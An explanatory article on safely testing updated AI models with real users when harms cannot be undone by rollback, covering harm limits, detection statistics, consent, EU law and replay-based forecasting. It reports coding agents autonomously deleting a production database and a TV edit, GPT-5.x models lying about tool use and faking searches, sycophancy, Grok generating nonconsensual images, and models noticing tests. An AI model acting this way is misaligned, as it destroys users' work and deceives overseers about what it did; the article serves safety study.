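# Safe online testing of updated AI models when harmful outputs cannot be undone

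## What a live trial is, and what a rollback cannot undo

Companies that offer AI assistants keep changing them after release. They retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools. A developer usually gives the updated model, called the candidate version, to some real users first and watches the results to decide whether it should replace the current version. This test is a live trial. If the candidate does badly, the developer returns its users to the current version, which engineers call a rollback.

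A rollback changes the assistant's future answers, but it has no effect on answers people have already read or on actions an AI agent (a model that operates software on a user's behalf) has already taken. Some harm from a trial can therefore outlast it, and the developer has to plan for that harm before any user sees the candidate.

### How a deployed model changes

The deepest kind of update involves new post-training, the stage in which a developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and shapes how it answers people. OpenAI describes how it does this in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring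 answers more likely. By then, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. For each update, its teams often test many small training adjustments separately, merge them into one model and evaluate the result.

An update can also change how a model behaves without retraining it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced complaints about the company's coding agent to three such changes, all of which gave users worse results. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It had also tried to clear old reasoning from idle sessions once, but a bug cleared it on every later turn as well. Finally, it had added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text, asking for final responses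 of 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more.

Adding a tool is also an update, because an assistant that can now issue refunds can do new kinds of damage even if its model has not changed. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant whose team ships changes every week. The team logs the model, the tool calls and the final checks separately so that operators can roll back only the part that failed.

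### Why developers test on real users

Prepared tests cover only the uses that their writers thought of. Anthropic tested its 100-word instruction internally for several weeks and saw no regression. After the complaints it ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for two models. OpenAI had a similar gap at a larger scale. People had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year before and had not made a primary focus of its safety work. Replay, in which the candidate answers recorded conversations, comes closer to real use, but no user sees the answers or acts on them.

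It is also hard to tell a good version from a bad one. Conventional software crashes or returns an error when it fails. With language models there is "rarely a clean 'working' or 'broken' signal", according to Burns (2025) in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk about building Microsoft's Azure Copilot. A change makes some answers better and others worse, so a developer can only judge it in aggregate, over many different inputs. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports experiments in which additions to a prompt that seemed like plain improvements moved three measures in different directions: how well the model kept to a strict data format, cited its sources and followed instructions. Real users supply the volume and variety of inputs needed to judge a change.

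### Splitting the traffic

Suppose an assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a day. The developer sends a random 1% of them to the candidate model and the rest to the current version. Two days later, the developer sees a problem and rolls back.

| | Current version, conversations a day | Candidate version, conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| During the trial | 990,000 | 10,000 |
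| After the rollback | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Each conversation or task in which a user receives the candidate's output is one exposure, so this trial creates 10,000 exposures a day. The trial is an A/B test because it assigns users to versions at random, so a difference in results too large to be chance comes from the versions rather than the users. The current version's measured performance is the baseline, and the trial must not perform below it.

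If the first two days had gone well, the developer might have moved to 5%, then 25%, and so on. A release like this, with a growing share and a decision before each increase, is called a staged rollout. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends starting at 5–10% of traffic, watching delays, error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back at once if satisfaction falls. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* describes a rollout that expanded by region and language, with the old system kept ready throughout.

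The last row of the table is identical to the first, so the rollback has fully restored the original traffic routing. But 20,000 conversations took place in between. Irreversible harm is harm that remains after a rollback because someone has read, copied or acted on the output.

### What ordinary software releases take for granted

Live trials of AI models borrow their form from software engineering, where a new release goes first to a small group called the canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a web service whose new release fails on 20% of requests. Sending the release only 5% of the traffic keeps the overall failure rate to 1% instead of 20%, because the damage is proportional to the traffic exposed. Google counts this damage against an error budget, the amount of failure a service can allow while still meeting its targets.

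This reasoning depends on two assumptions. One is that each fault does little harm. A failed request costs the user a moment and a second try, and the loss stops growing once the release is rolled back. Google notes in a footnote that its calculation covers only availability and leaves out incidents such as data leaks. The chapter also warns against sending artificial requests to a billing system, which might charge real customers' cards.

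The other assumption is that faults show quickly. The chapter's preferred measures are error codes and response times, which a computer can read within seconds and compare between the two groups. A fluent, prompt but wrong answer counts as a success on both. Research has done little to solve this problem. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that the work on staged software releases concerns engagement or system metrics, and that few researchers have formally studied releasing models when the data those models meet is changing.

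### Four kinds of output that outlast a trial

Advice that a reader has already absorbed is the most common example of what a rollback cannot undo, and probably the hardest to detect. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured how much one conversation can change someone's belief. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. In the first study, with 1,092 people, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory. In a second study, the ordinary GPT-4o raised it by 11.9 points. Both models were instructed to persuade, so the figures do not show how much a merely faulty update would mislead people. In the first study, people who heard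 the case for the theory rated the chatbot as more informative and more collaborative than people who heard the case against it, and their trust in AI rose more. A developer who relied on user ratings in a live trial would therefore have missed this harm.

Correction worked in these studies. A second conversation revealed the deception and rebutted the specific false claims, and in the first study participants' belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But every participant was still in the session, and the researchers could rebut exactly what each had heard. Plain retractions do worse. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment, in which participants read that a waterworks had shut because a company dumped toxic chemicals, then read that no evidence incriminated the company, and still held it responsible. Psychologists call this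 the continued influence effect. A developer who rolls back a model without contacting anyone provides neither a tailored rebuttal nor a plain retraction.

Text and images also spread beyond the conversation. In January 2026 the social network X blocked its chatbot Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people* (Thubron, 2026) cites a report that the platform was producing 6,700 nonconsensual sexual images an hour. The block applied to new requests, and by some accounts users could get around it. It could not remove pictures that people had already saved or reposted. The fault was public and drew protest, so it was easy to notice, but the assumption that harm is easy to repair fails here because somebody has to find and remove each copy separately.

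Copied text can also do damage that is harder to notice. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated small communities in which language models wrote articles from a mixture of accurate and inaccurate reports. After two shared rounds, writers in one branch received the previous round's articles as part of their material, while writers in the other received matched outside material instead. By the fifth round, the share of articles containing the complete false claim was 7.29 percentage points higher in the branch that reused articles, though outright endorsement of the claim had fallen by 8.33 points. The writers tended to drop the endorsement but keep the detail as an unresolved report, which other writers could pick up. The simulation had no human editors, and three quarters of the steady outside supply was false, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the web.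 Even so, anyone tracing the errors of a withdrawn candidate by searching for articles that assert the false claim would miss those that only mention it.

The third case is a decision that someone made on wrong information. A well-documented example is the ban on away fans at a football match in Birmingham. On 16 October 2025, a local safety advisory group recommended that Aston Villa give no tickets to visiting supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv. After public criticism, the group asked West Midlands Police for a written report so that it could reconsider. That report, dated 24 October, described an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, lists this error among eight inaccuracies. One interviewee told the inspectors that the error came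 from a search with Microsoft Copilot. The Villa match went ahead on 6 November without the away fans.

Copilot should not be blamed for the ban, because the group had first decided on it eight days before the report, and most of the eight errors had nothing to do with an invented match. But the case shows how long a problem can take to surface. On 6 January 2026 the chief constable was still telling a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI for the report, and Cooke's letter followed on 14 January, almost ten weeks after the match. In August the police complaints body, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Microsoft's records would presumably have shown an ordinary, successful search. Both assumptions fail here, because nobody could replay the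 match with the fans present and nothing in the product signalled a fault.

With agents, by contrast, a fault can be obvious at once and still do severe damage. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the whole customer database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relays the founder's account that this took nine seconds. The agent had met a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it on its own. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains why the loss was permanent: the cloud provider asked for no confirmation, the backups were on the same storage volume as the data, and the newest restore point elsewhere was months old. Rental customers lost reservations, and the firm rebuilt what it could by hand. In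 another case, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports the loss of a finished season and months of work. Payments and messages can also be hard to undo, though to varying degrees. A bank can often return a payment, but an email that the wrong person has read cannot be taken back.

### Harm per exposure, exposures and detection delay

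How much irreversible harm a trial does depends on three quantities. Harm per exposure is the average harm that one use of the candidate causes. It combines how often harm occurs with how bad it is, the two parts of risk as defined by Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. The number of exposures depends on the candidate's share of the traffic and on how long the trial runs. The detection delay is the time between the first harmful output and the decision to stop. Roughly, then:

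expected harm = harm per exposure × exposures per day × detection delay in days

In the example above, suppose that the current version gives a seriously harmful answer in 1 conversation out of 10,000 and the candidate in 3 out of 10,000, and count all such answers as equally bad. At 10,000 exposures a day and a detection delay of two days, the candidate gives about 6 harmful answers, of which 2 would have occurred anyway. A full release with the same delay would have given 600, of which 200 would have occurred anyway. The reason to start small is that it cuts the number of extra harmful answers from 400 to 4.

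However, the delay would not be the same. On its first day the small trial yields about 3 harmful answers where the baseline predicts 1, and the current version would produce 3 or more by chance in that many conversations on about one day in twelve. A full release yields 300 where the baseline predicts 100, too large a difference to be chance. A smaller trial therefore does less harm per day but tends to lengthen the delay. Software engineers have this problem much less. If 20% of the same 10,000 daily conversations ended in an error message, operators would see more than 80 failures an hour. The calculation also understates the AI developer's difficulty, because it assumes that somebody recognises every harmful answer as harmful.

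Delays vary widely in practice. In July 2025, an update fed old instructions to Grok, which posted publicly on X. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code lasted 34, 15 and 4 days, including the time for diagnosis and repair. Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, partly because each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule.

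If an agent deleted a database, even instant detection would not help, because the first harmful output causes the entire loss. Giving the updated model 1% of traffic makes such a deletion about a hundred times less likely on a given day than a full release would, but it does not reduce the damage if one happens.

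## Setting the limits of the trial: how much harm, to whom, and with what consent

Rolling back a model does not undo all the harm it caused, so before a live trial starts, the developer has to set a harm limit, which is the amount of irreversible harm it is willing to risk. A team that waits for results will make this decision close to a launch date, with a strong incentive to treat each bad case as bad luck. The developer also has to decide who will bear the risk and whether they must agree to it first.

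### An example in numbers

Suppose an assistant handles 10 million conversations a day, ten times as many as the assistant in the earlier example. A severe output here means an answer or action that does serious irreversible harm, such as a wrong drug dose that the user takes. The team knows from long experience that the current version gives 2 severe outputs per 100,000 conversations. The candidate gives 6 per 100,000, but the team does not know this and is running the trial to find out.

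| | Candidate on 1% of traffic | Candidate on 100% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day with the candidate | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Severe outputs a day if the candidate were as good as the current version | 2 | 200 |
| Severe outputs a day from the candidate | 6 | 600 |
| Severe outputs from the candidate over a two-day detection delay | 12 | 1,200 |

Of the 12 severe outputs in the last row, the current version would have given about 4 anyway, so the update accounts for about 8. A team can count the 12 if it recognises them, but it can only estimate the 8, because it has no record of how the same conversations would have gone with the current version. A limit on all severe outputs from the candidate is therefore easier to enforce than a limit on only those the update adds.

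### Three kinds of limit

The team can cap the number of severe outputs over the whole trial, say at 20. Dividing the cap by the highest rate the team considers plausible gives a maximum number of exposures. For example, if the team assumes that the candidate is no worse than the current version, which produces 2 severe outputs per 100,000 exposures, the cap allows 1 million exposures, or ten days at 1% of traffic. But the candidate's true rate is 6 per 100,000, so those ten days would produce about 60 severe outputs. Because the assumed rate may be too low, a careful team also counts severe outputs as they come to light.

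The team has to stop the trial well before it has counted 20 severe outputs. If each one takes two days to come to light, about 12 more will have happened by the time the team learns of the eighth. At full traffic, the candidate would pass 20 in 48 minutes, before anyone knew of the first. A cap on total harm therefore also limits how fast a developer can enlarge the trial.

**Average performance.** The team requires the whole service, both versions together, to stay within some margin of the baseline. Suppose it tolerates a 5% rise in the rate of severe outputs. With the candidate on 1% of traffic, the combined rate rises 2%, from 2 to 2.04 per 100,000, and the trial passes. It would also pass with the candidate on 2.5% of traffic, where the rise is exactly 5% and the candidate causes 10 extra severe outputs a day. The limit does not restrict how long the trial runs, so a 100-day trial could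 cause 1,000 extra severe outputs without breaking it.

A limit on the average outcome is still appropriate for harm that people can easily reverse. If the updated model sometimes writes a clumsy answer or picks a meeting time that the user has to change, the harm is small and brief, and better answers elsewhere make up for it. The average becomes misleading when it combines outcomes that cannot offset each other. In a single satisfaction score, slightly better phrasing in a million conversations can hide a handful of answers that recommend dangerous doses.

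Much of the theory that might guide a trial concerns averages. In online learning, the study of algorithms that act and improve as results arrive, the usual measure is regret, which is how much worse the algorithm does than a good reference strategy would have. The usual goal is for average regret per round to shrink towards zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that an algorithm can reach that goal while making any number of mistakes, each as harmful as you like. For example, if an algorithm's extra mistakes equal the square root of the number of conversations, it makes 1,000 in the first 1 million conversations, or 1 in 1,000, and 10,000 in the first 100 million, or 1 in 10,000. The rate of mistakes is ten times lower, but ten times as many people have been harmed.

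Plaut and colleagues use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error, and they ask that the total chance of one approach zero. They calculate the chance of avoiding catastrophe over a period by multiplying the chances of avoiding it at each step. If each agent task carries a one-in-a-million risk of irreparable harm, the chance of completing 3 million tasks without any such harm is about 5%.

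**Each single output.** The team can also forbid any answer or action whose own chance of severe harm is above some threshold, even if the average risk is low. This suits acts in which one output causes the entire loss, such as deleting a customer database, where the team wants no cases at all. But the threshold has to be extremely low to be useful by itself. For a 99% chance that a trial of 3 million tasks deletes nothing, the risk per task can be at most about 1 in 300 million. The team can't confirm a risk that low by observation, because it would need hundreds of millions of tasks without a deletion. It has to meet the threshold by limiting what the system can do. An agent that has no permission to delete, or that must ask a person first, meets it by design.

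Plaut and colleagues also have the learner ask a person, a mentor who shows it what to do in the current situation. They prove that in general a learner that consults the mentor less and less often will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, their algorithm brings both its total regret and its rate of questions down towards zero. The second condition is doubtful for language models, since a small change in a user's message, such as a mention of pregnancy, can make good advice dangerous.

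Other researchers have proved that an algorithm can respect safety constraints without asking anyone. According to Plaut and colleagues, those proofs assume that the learner starts with a safe strategy, is reset periodically, and observes the harm it causes. In a live trial, the current version can more or less serve as the safe strategy. But the trial cannot reset a user who has taken the wrong dose, and many harms never reach the developer's records.

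A team will probably want all the limits at once: an average for ordinary quality, a cap on total harm for severe but individually bearable outputs, and a ban on any unapproved act that could do unbounded damage. These limits still need numbers, and the 20 used above was arbitrary. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that whether a risk is acceptable is partly a moral question, which neither the safety team nor its managers should settle alone, and that it calls for an inquiry into what society finds acceptable. Engineers in older industries can often look up the threshold in an approved standard, but no such standard exists for new general-purpose models.

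Without an agreed limit on harm, the obvious comparison is with the harm the current version already does. Twenty severe outputs are a tenth of the 200 it causes in a day. The weakness of this comparison is that nobody may have agreed to those 200 either.

### How much harm it takes to find a harm

Suppose the candidate introduces a kind of harm that the current version never causes. It appears in a fraction p of conversations, independently from one conversation to the next. The chance that n conversations pass without a single case is

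(1 − p)ⁿ

If a given value of p makes this chance smaller than 5%, a clean record would be a surprise at that value. A team that has seen a clean record can therefore rule it out with 95% confidence. The borderline value solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3 / n

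If a harm occurs zero times in n conversations, its true rate is probably below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After one day without a case at 1% of traffic, or 100,000 conversations, the team knows only that the harm probably occurs in fewer than about 3 conversations per 100,000. A full release could still cause up to 300 cases a day.

By the same formula, a trial needs n = 3/p exposures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs at rate p. **A trial of that size causes n × p = 3 cases of the harm on average**, whether it occurs in one conversation in a thousand or one in a million. Rarity only changes how long the trial takes. Detecting a one-in-a-million harm takes 3 million exposures, or 30 days at 1% of traffic. Giving the candidate all the traffic would cut this to about seven hours and cause the same three cases on average.

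A team can reduce the expected number of harmful cases in a trial by accepting a lower chance of detecting the harm. With one expected case, the team has a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and a 99% chance requires about 4.6 expected cases.

The figure of three assumes that the trial runs to its planned end. If the team recognised the first case at once and stopped, the average would drop to just under one. But teams do not recognise every case, and this probably raises the figure by much more than early stopping lowers it. If they spot one case in ten, a 95% chance of noticing a one-in-a-million harm takes 30 million exposures, or 300 days at 1%, and the full run harms about 30 people. Even a team that stops at the first case it recognises will have harmed about ten people on average by then.

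Assuming that exposures are independent is also optimistic. Some faults appear only in one kind of use, such as questions about a particular medicine or a tax form that people fill in once a year. A trial that runs in the wrong month can collect 3 million exposures with no harm and still include none of the conversations that would trigger the fault.

When people can repair a harm, allowing three cases is usually an acceptable way to learn about it. If even one case would be too many, a live trial is the wrong way to find the harm, and the team has to look for it in replay or make the harmful act impossible.

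### What it is worth to wait

Looking elsewhere for evidence first delays the benefits of a good candidate model. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends heavily on whether the harm can be undone. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the basic argument for this in 1974, and Claude Henry independently published a similar one that year. Arrow and Fisher considered the development of wild land, which can be built on later, when more is known, but cannot be restored once built on. Comparing only the average gain with the average loss ignores this difference and so favours irreversible acts too often.

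In a release decision the effect is easy to compute. Suppose the candidate has a 90% chance of being sound, which would bring a gain of 10 units, and a 10% chance of a fault that would cost 60. Releasing it now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

On a simple average the release looks worthwhile. Now suppose the team can first learn the truth harmlessly, at a cost of 1 in delayed benefit. If the candidate is sound, the team releases it and gains 9. If it is faulty, the team drops it and loses nothing. That plan is worth

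0.9 × (10 − 1) = 8.1

So the chance to learn before acting adds 5.1, more than the release itself was worth. Suppose instead that the team could reverse the loss at a cost of 6. Releasing now would then be worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.4

which beats waiting. The break-even point is a reversal cost of 9. If putting things right costs less than that, the team should release and repair, and otherwise it should learn first. The common software practice of shipping early and fixing later is a sensible answer to the reversible case. With the irreversible loss of 60, waiting stays the better plan until the delay eats up two thirds of the gain.

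The argument assumes that learning does no harm and that it is complete, and a live trial meets these conditions only in part. If 1% of users receive the candidate and harm grows in proportion to that share, the expected loss during the trial is 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06, which hardly matters. If the trial has a 5% chance of missing the fault, the expected loss from releasing a bad model anyway is 0.1 × 0.05 × 60, or 0.3. In this example, missed faults cause five times as much expected loss as the trial itself, which is a reason to run it longer. A pause without testing has no value of this kind, because the team learns nothing from it.

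A serious argument against a long, small trial is that the current version also harms people, just as irreversibly. Suppose the candidate produced 1 severe output per 100,000 and the current version produced 2. A month-long trial at 1% of traffic would leave almost all users on the worse version, and they would receive nearly 3,000 severe outputs that a prompt full release would have prevented. Waiting is cautious only when the team has no particular reason to think the candidate is safer. An update that fixes a known danger should have a much shorter trial than one that makes answers livelier.

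### Who should take part

The harm a trial does depends on how many outputs it produces and who receives them. Employees usually go first because they know they are testing something, can recognise a strange answer, and know whom to tell. But there are few of them, and they use the product differently from other people. A company whose 2,000 employees each hold ten conversations a day gets 20,000 exposures a day. At that pace, it would need 150 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in a million conversations. Even several weeks of staff use may miss a fault that is common outside the company, as happened with Anthropic's 100-word instruction.

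The next group is volunteers who have signed up to try unfinished versions. They expect faults, and the developer can tell them what to watch for and contact them afterwards, which makes correction possible. After withdrawing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add an opt-in testing phase before some launches. A developer can compare versions fairly by assigning volunteers to them at random, but volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, so the result strictly holds only for people like them.

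The developer should exclude some users, such as children and people in a mental health crisis, from the early stages. They are more likely to act on a bad answer, so the harm per exposure is higher, and they are less able to give meaningful consent. The developer can use account information to keep minors on the current version and a classifier (a smaller model that labels text) to spot signs of crisis, though both methods will miss some people.

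Excluding people also distorts what the trial measures. Suppose half of the candidate's severe outputs occur in conversations with people in crisis. Excluding those people cuts the harm at 1% of traffic from 6 cases a day to about 3. It also lowers the candidate's measured rate to 3 severe outputs per 100,000, not far from the baseline of 2, although a full release would still produce 600 a day. The team has to exclude the same people from the comparison group and study the excluded conversations some other way before releasing the candidate to those people.

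If a crisis becomes apparent while the candidate is handling a conversation, the developer may rightly move the user to the current version. The developer must still attribute the outcome to the candidate, because otherwise the candidate's record would omit its worst conversations.

A developer can limit the trial to vetted organisations when a model has dangerous abilities or an agent has power over important systems. These partners can keep backups, restrict what the agent can access, and assign staff to watch it. The developer also knows who received each output. However, a trial with vetted partners shows little about how the public would use or misuse the model.

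### What European law requires

European Union law dictates some of these choices. Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act, as adopted, govern tests of high-risk AI systems "in real world conditions" outside regulatory sandboxes, which are test programmes that public authorities supervise. High-risk systems include those with sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, law enforcement and border control.

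The company must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority for approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. A test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test. People who are vulnerable because of age or disability must be appropriately protected but need not be excluded. The company must report any serious incident and act immediately to limit the harm. If it cannot limit the harm, it must suspend or end the test.

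Participants must give informed consent beforehand. Article 61 lists what they must be told, including the purpose of the test, how long their part will last, their right to refuse or leave without giving a reason, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded. The company must date and document the consent and give them a copy. The Act makes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the company must delete their data afterwards. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141*, part of the Act's preamble, justifies the safeguards on the grounds that testing may have consequences for individuals, and adds that this consent is separate from consent to process personal data.

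The condition most relevant here is that the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded". This limits each output individually. It works well for a rejected job application, since the employer can reconsider the applicant, but it is much harder to apply to advice. People can try to disregard a statement after learning that it was false, but the research on continued influence suggests they often fail. Read strictly, the condition would rule out real-world tests of high-risk systems whose main output is advice that people act on immediately.

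A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), extends Article 60 to AI in products under a first group of EU product safety laws, which includes medical devices. For a second group, which covers aircraft and now machinery, it adds Article 60a, which lets each member state decide whether to permit real-world tests. A state that does so must carry over most of the conditions in Article 60, including consent, but the reversibility condition is not among them. This may be for the practical reason that nobody can reverse a machine's movement. For some of the systems most able to injure people physically, a more general duty to ensure "a high level of protection" therefore replaces the reversibility condition.

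Article 60 has applied only since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The Omnibus did not change that date. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date stands, apart from provisions with their own dates. The Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products.

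On a plain reading, this has an odd result until December 2027. A company can sell a recruitment system across the EU without meeting the Act's requirements on risk management and human oversight. But to test the system first on a few hundred applicants under Article 60, it needs an approved plan and each applicant's consent.

Most live trials of general assistants fall outside these articles. A chatbot for everyday questions is not high-risk just because somebody might ask it about a job or a medicine. Article 60 also covers tests before a system goes on the market, whereas a live trial usually changes a product that people already use. The 1% trial in the running example could therefore take place in the EU without participants' consent under Article 61, although data protection and consumer law would still apply.

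### Whether users must agree

The law mostly leaves the matter open, so developers have to decide it on ethical grounds, and people disagree about the answer. The dispute became prominent in 2014, when researchers published an experiment in which Facebook had changed the emotional tone of the posts shown to nearly 700,000 users without telling them. The bioethicist and legal scholar Michelle Meyer defended experiments of this kind against much of the criticism. Meyer argued that Facebook could have changed the feed for everyone and few people would have called that an experiment. But a company that releases something untested is also experimenting on all its users, and it learns little because it has no comparison group. Meyer used the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to object to comparing two options but not to using either one alone.

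Meyer and colleagues reported in 2019, from 16 studies with 5,873 participants, that people often judged a test comparing two policies inappropriate even when they would have accepted giving either policy to everyone. A year later, however, Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked its worst option. If they are right, much of the objection to a trial is an objection to one of the versions, and it would also apply to a full release of that version.

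The running example supports Meyer on the amount of harm. A rule that made trials difficult but left releases alone would push developers to release without a trial, which in the example does a hundred times as much damage per day. The EU's rules are somewhat like this until December 2027.

Someone could accept all of these numbers and still object that participants have not consented. The law professor James Grimmelmann argued that the Facebook study was research on human beings, which requires informed consent, and that clicking through a company's terms of service does not provide it. The idea is that participants bear a risk so that other people can learn something, and may reasonably expect a say in that. Consent matters even more if the harm is irreversible, because withdrawing from a trial protects people only from future harm and does little for someone who has already followed dangerous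 advice.

Meyer compares a trial with an untested release, but a developer can do other things first, such as replay and a trial on volunteers. The argument works best when the developer would in good conscience give either version to everyone. If the team has a specific reason to suspect a new severe harm, it could not defend a full release, so the comparison no longer justifies a trial on people who do not know about it.

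An assistant this size could run the early stage only on users who opt in. That stage needs 100,000 conversations a day on the candidate. If users who produce 2% of the traffic opted in, the developer would have 200,000 conversations a day and could put half on the candidate and half on the current version for comparison. The volunteers may differ from other users, but this drawback seems acceptable while severe irreversible harm is still a real possibility. Later, when the developer has good evidence that the candidate is no worse than the current version, clear notice and an easy way to opt out may be enough, since a trial that covers a quarter of all traffic could hardly run on volunteers alone.

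Even perfect consent would not protect everyone, because a trial can harm people who are not in it. A person whose photograph a user alters never sees a consent form, and neither does someone who reads a false claim after it has been copied into an article. Article 60 makes the company liable for damage caused during the test, which may help these people afterwards if they find out where the harm came from. Beforehand, only the harm limit protects them, so the developer has to count them along with the users when setting it.

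## Testing the new version on recorded conversations before any user sees it

The team has to guess how often the candidate produces severe outputs to work out how many exposures a cap on those outputs allows. In the running example, it guessed 2 per 100,000 when the true rate was 6 per 100,000. The team can estimate the rate before the trial by running the candidate on recorded conversations and having graders, usually other models, check its answers. Replaying 200,000 conversations should produce about 12 severe outputs, as many as two days of the live trial, without harming anyone.

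### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI calls its form of replay Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* why ordinary safety tests were not enough. People write those tests or pick hard ones from past conversations, so the results show how a model behaves in difficult cases but not how often it misbehaves in everyday use. Models can also often detect that they are being tested.

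The team randomly samples user messages from recent conversations with the current version. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and discards the current version's answer and everything after it. The new version then writes its own answer in a copy of the live service, which engineers match to the original as closely as they can.

Next, an automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the team's list. The team adds any that matter, then writes instructions for a grader model to detect each kind on the list. It freezes these instructions so that it cannot later change them to improve a disappointing result. The share of answers that a grader flags is the forecast rate of that kind of misbehaviour.

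If the company releases the model, the team runs the same frozen graders on real conversations with it. The team then checks whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast rates were to the actual ones.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, leaving out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine were mostly kinds of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers registered forecasts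 before the release, then improved the method and filed final forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Replay did best at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across the three version changes, 13 rates of disallowed content moved by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay predicted the direction correctly for 12. OpenAI's usual test, a set of "challenging prompts" that had drawn bad answers from earlier models, got 7 right. Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremism, where its prompts drew no bad answers from any version and so could not show a change. Two of the three version changes had already happened when the researchers analysed them.

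The size of the rate is harder to forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 6 per 100,000 would have about an even chance of meaning a true rate between 4 and 9. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much further off. These are rates per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
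|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simplest alternative forecast is that every rate stays the same. Williams and colleagues scored both forecasts by how improbable each made the counts that followed. Replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It had a large gain on lying about tools, but a loss on fabricated facts cancelled that gain, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining shortfall. Replay came closer on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these rates, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones they will be.

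Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which opened its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast from replayed conversations was that this fault would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, so a team that used it to set the size of a live trial would have allowed 21 times too many exposures.

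To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own recorded traffic. Any gap between those answers and its behaviour in real use must come from the test environment. They then compared those answers with GPT-5.4's answers to the older GPT-5.2 conversations to isolate the effect of using old traffic. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect copy of the live service, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause of the environment errors was that the test and the live service ran the model on different software, a difference they have since removed.

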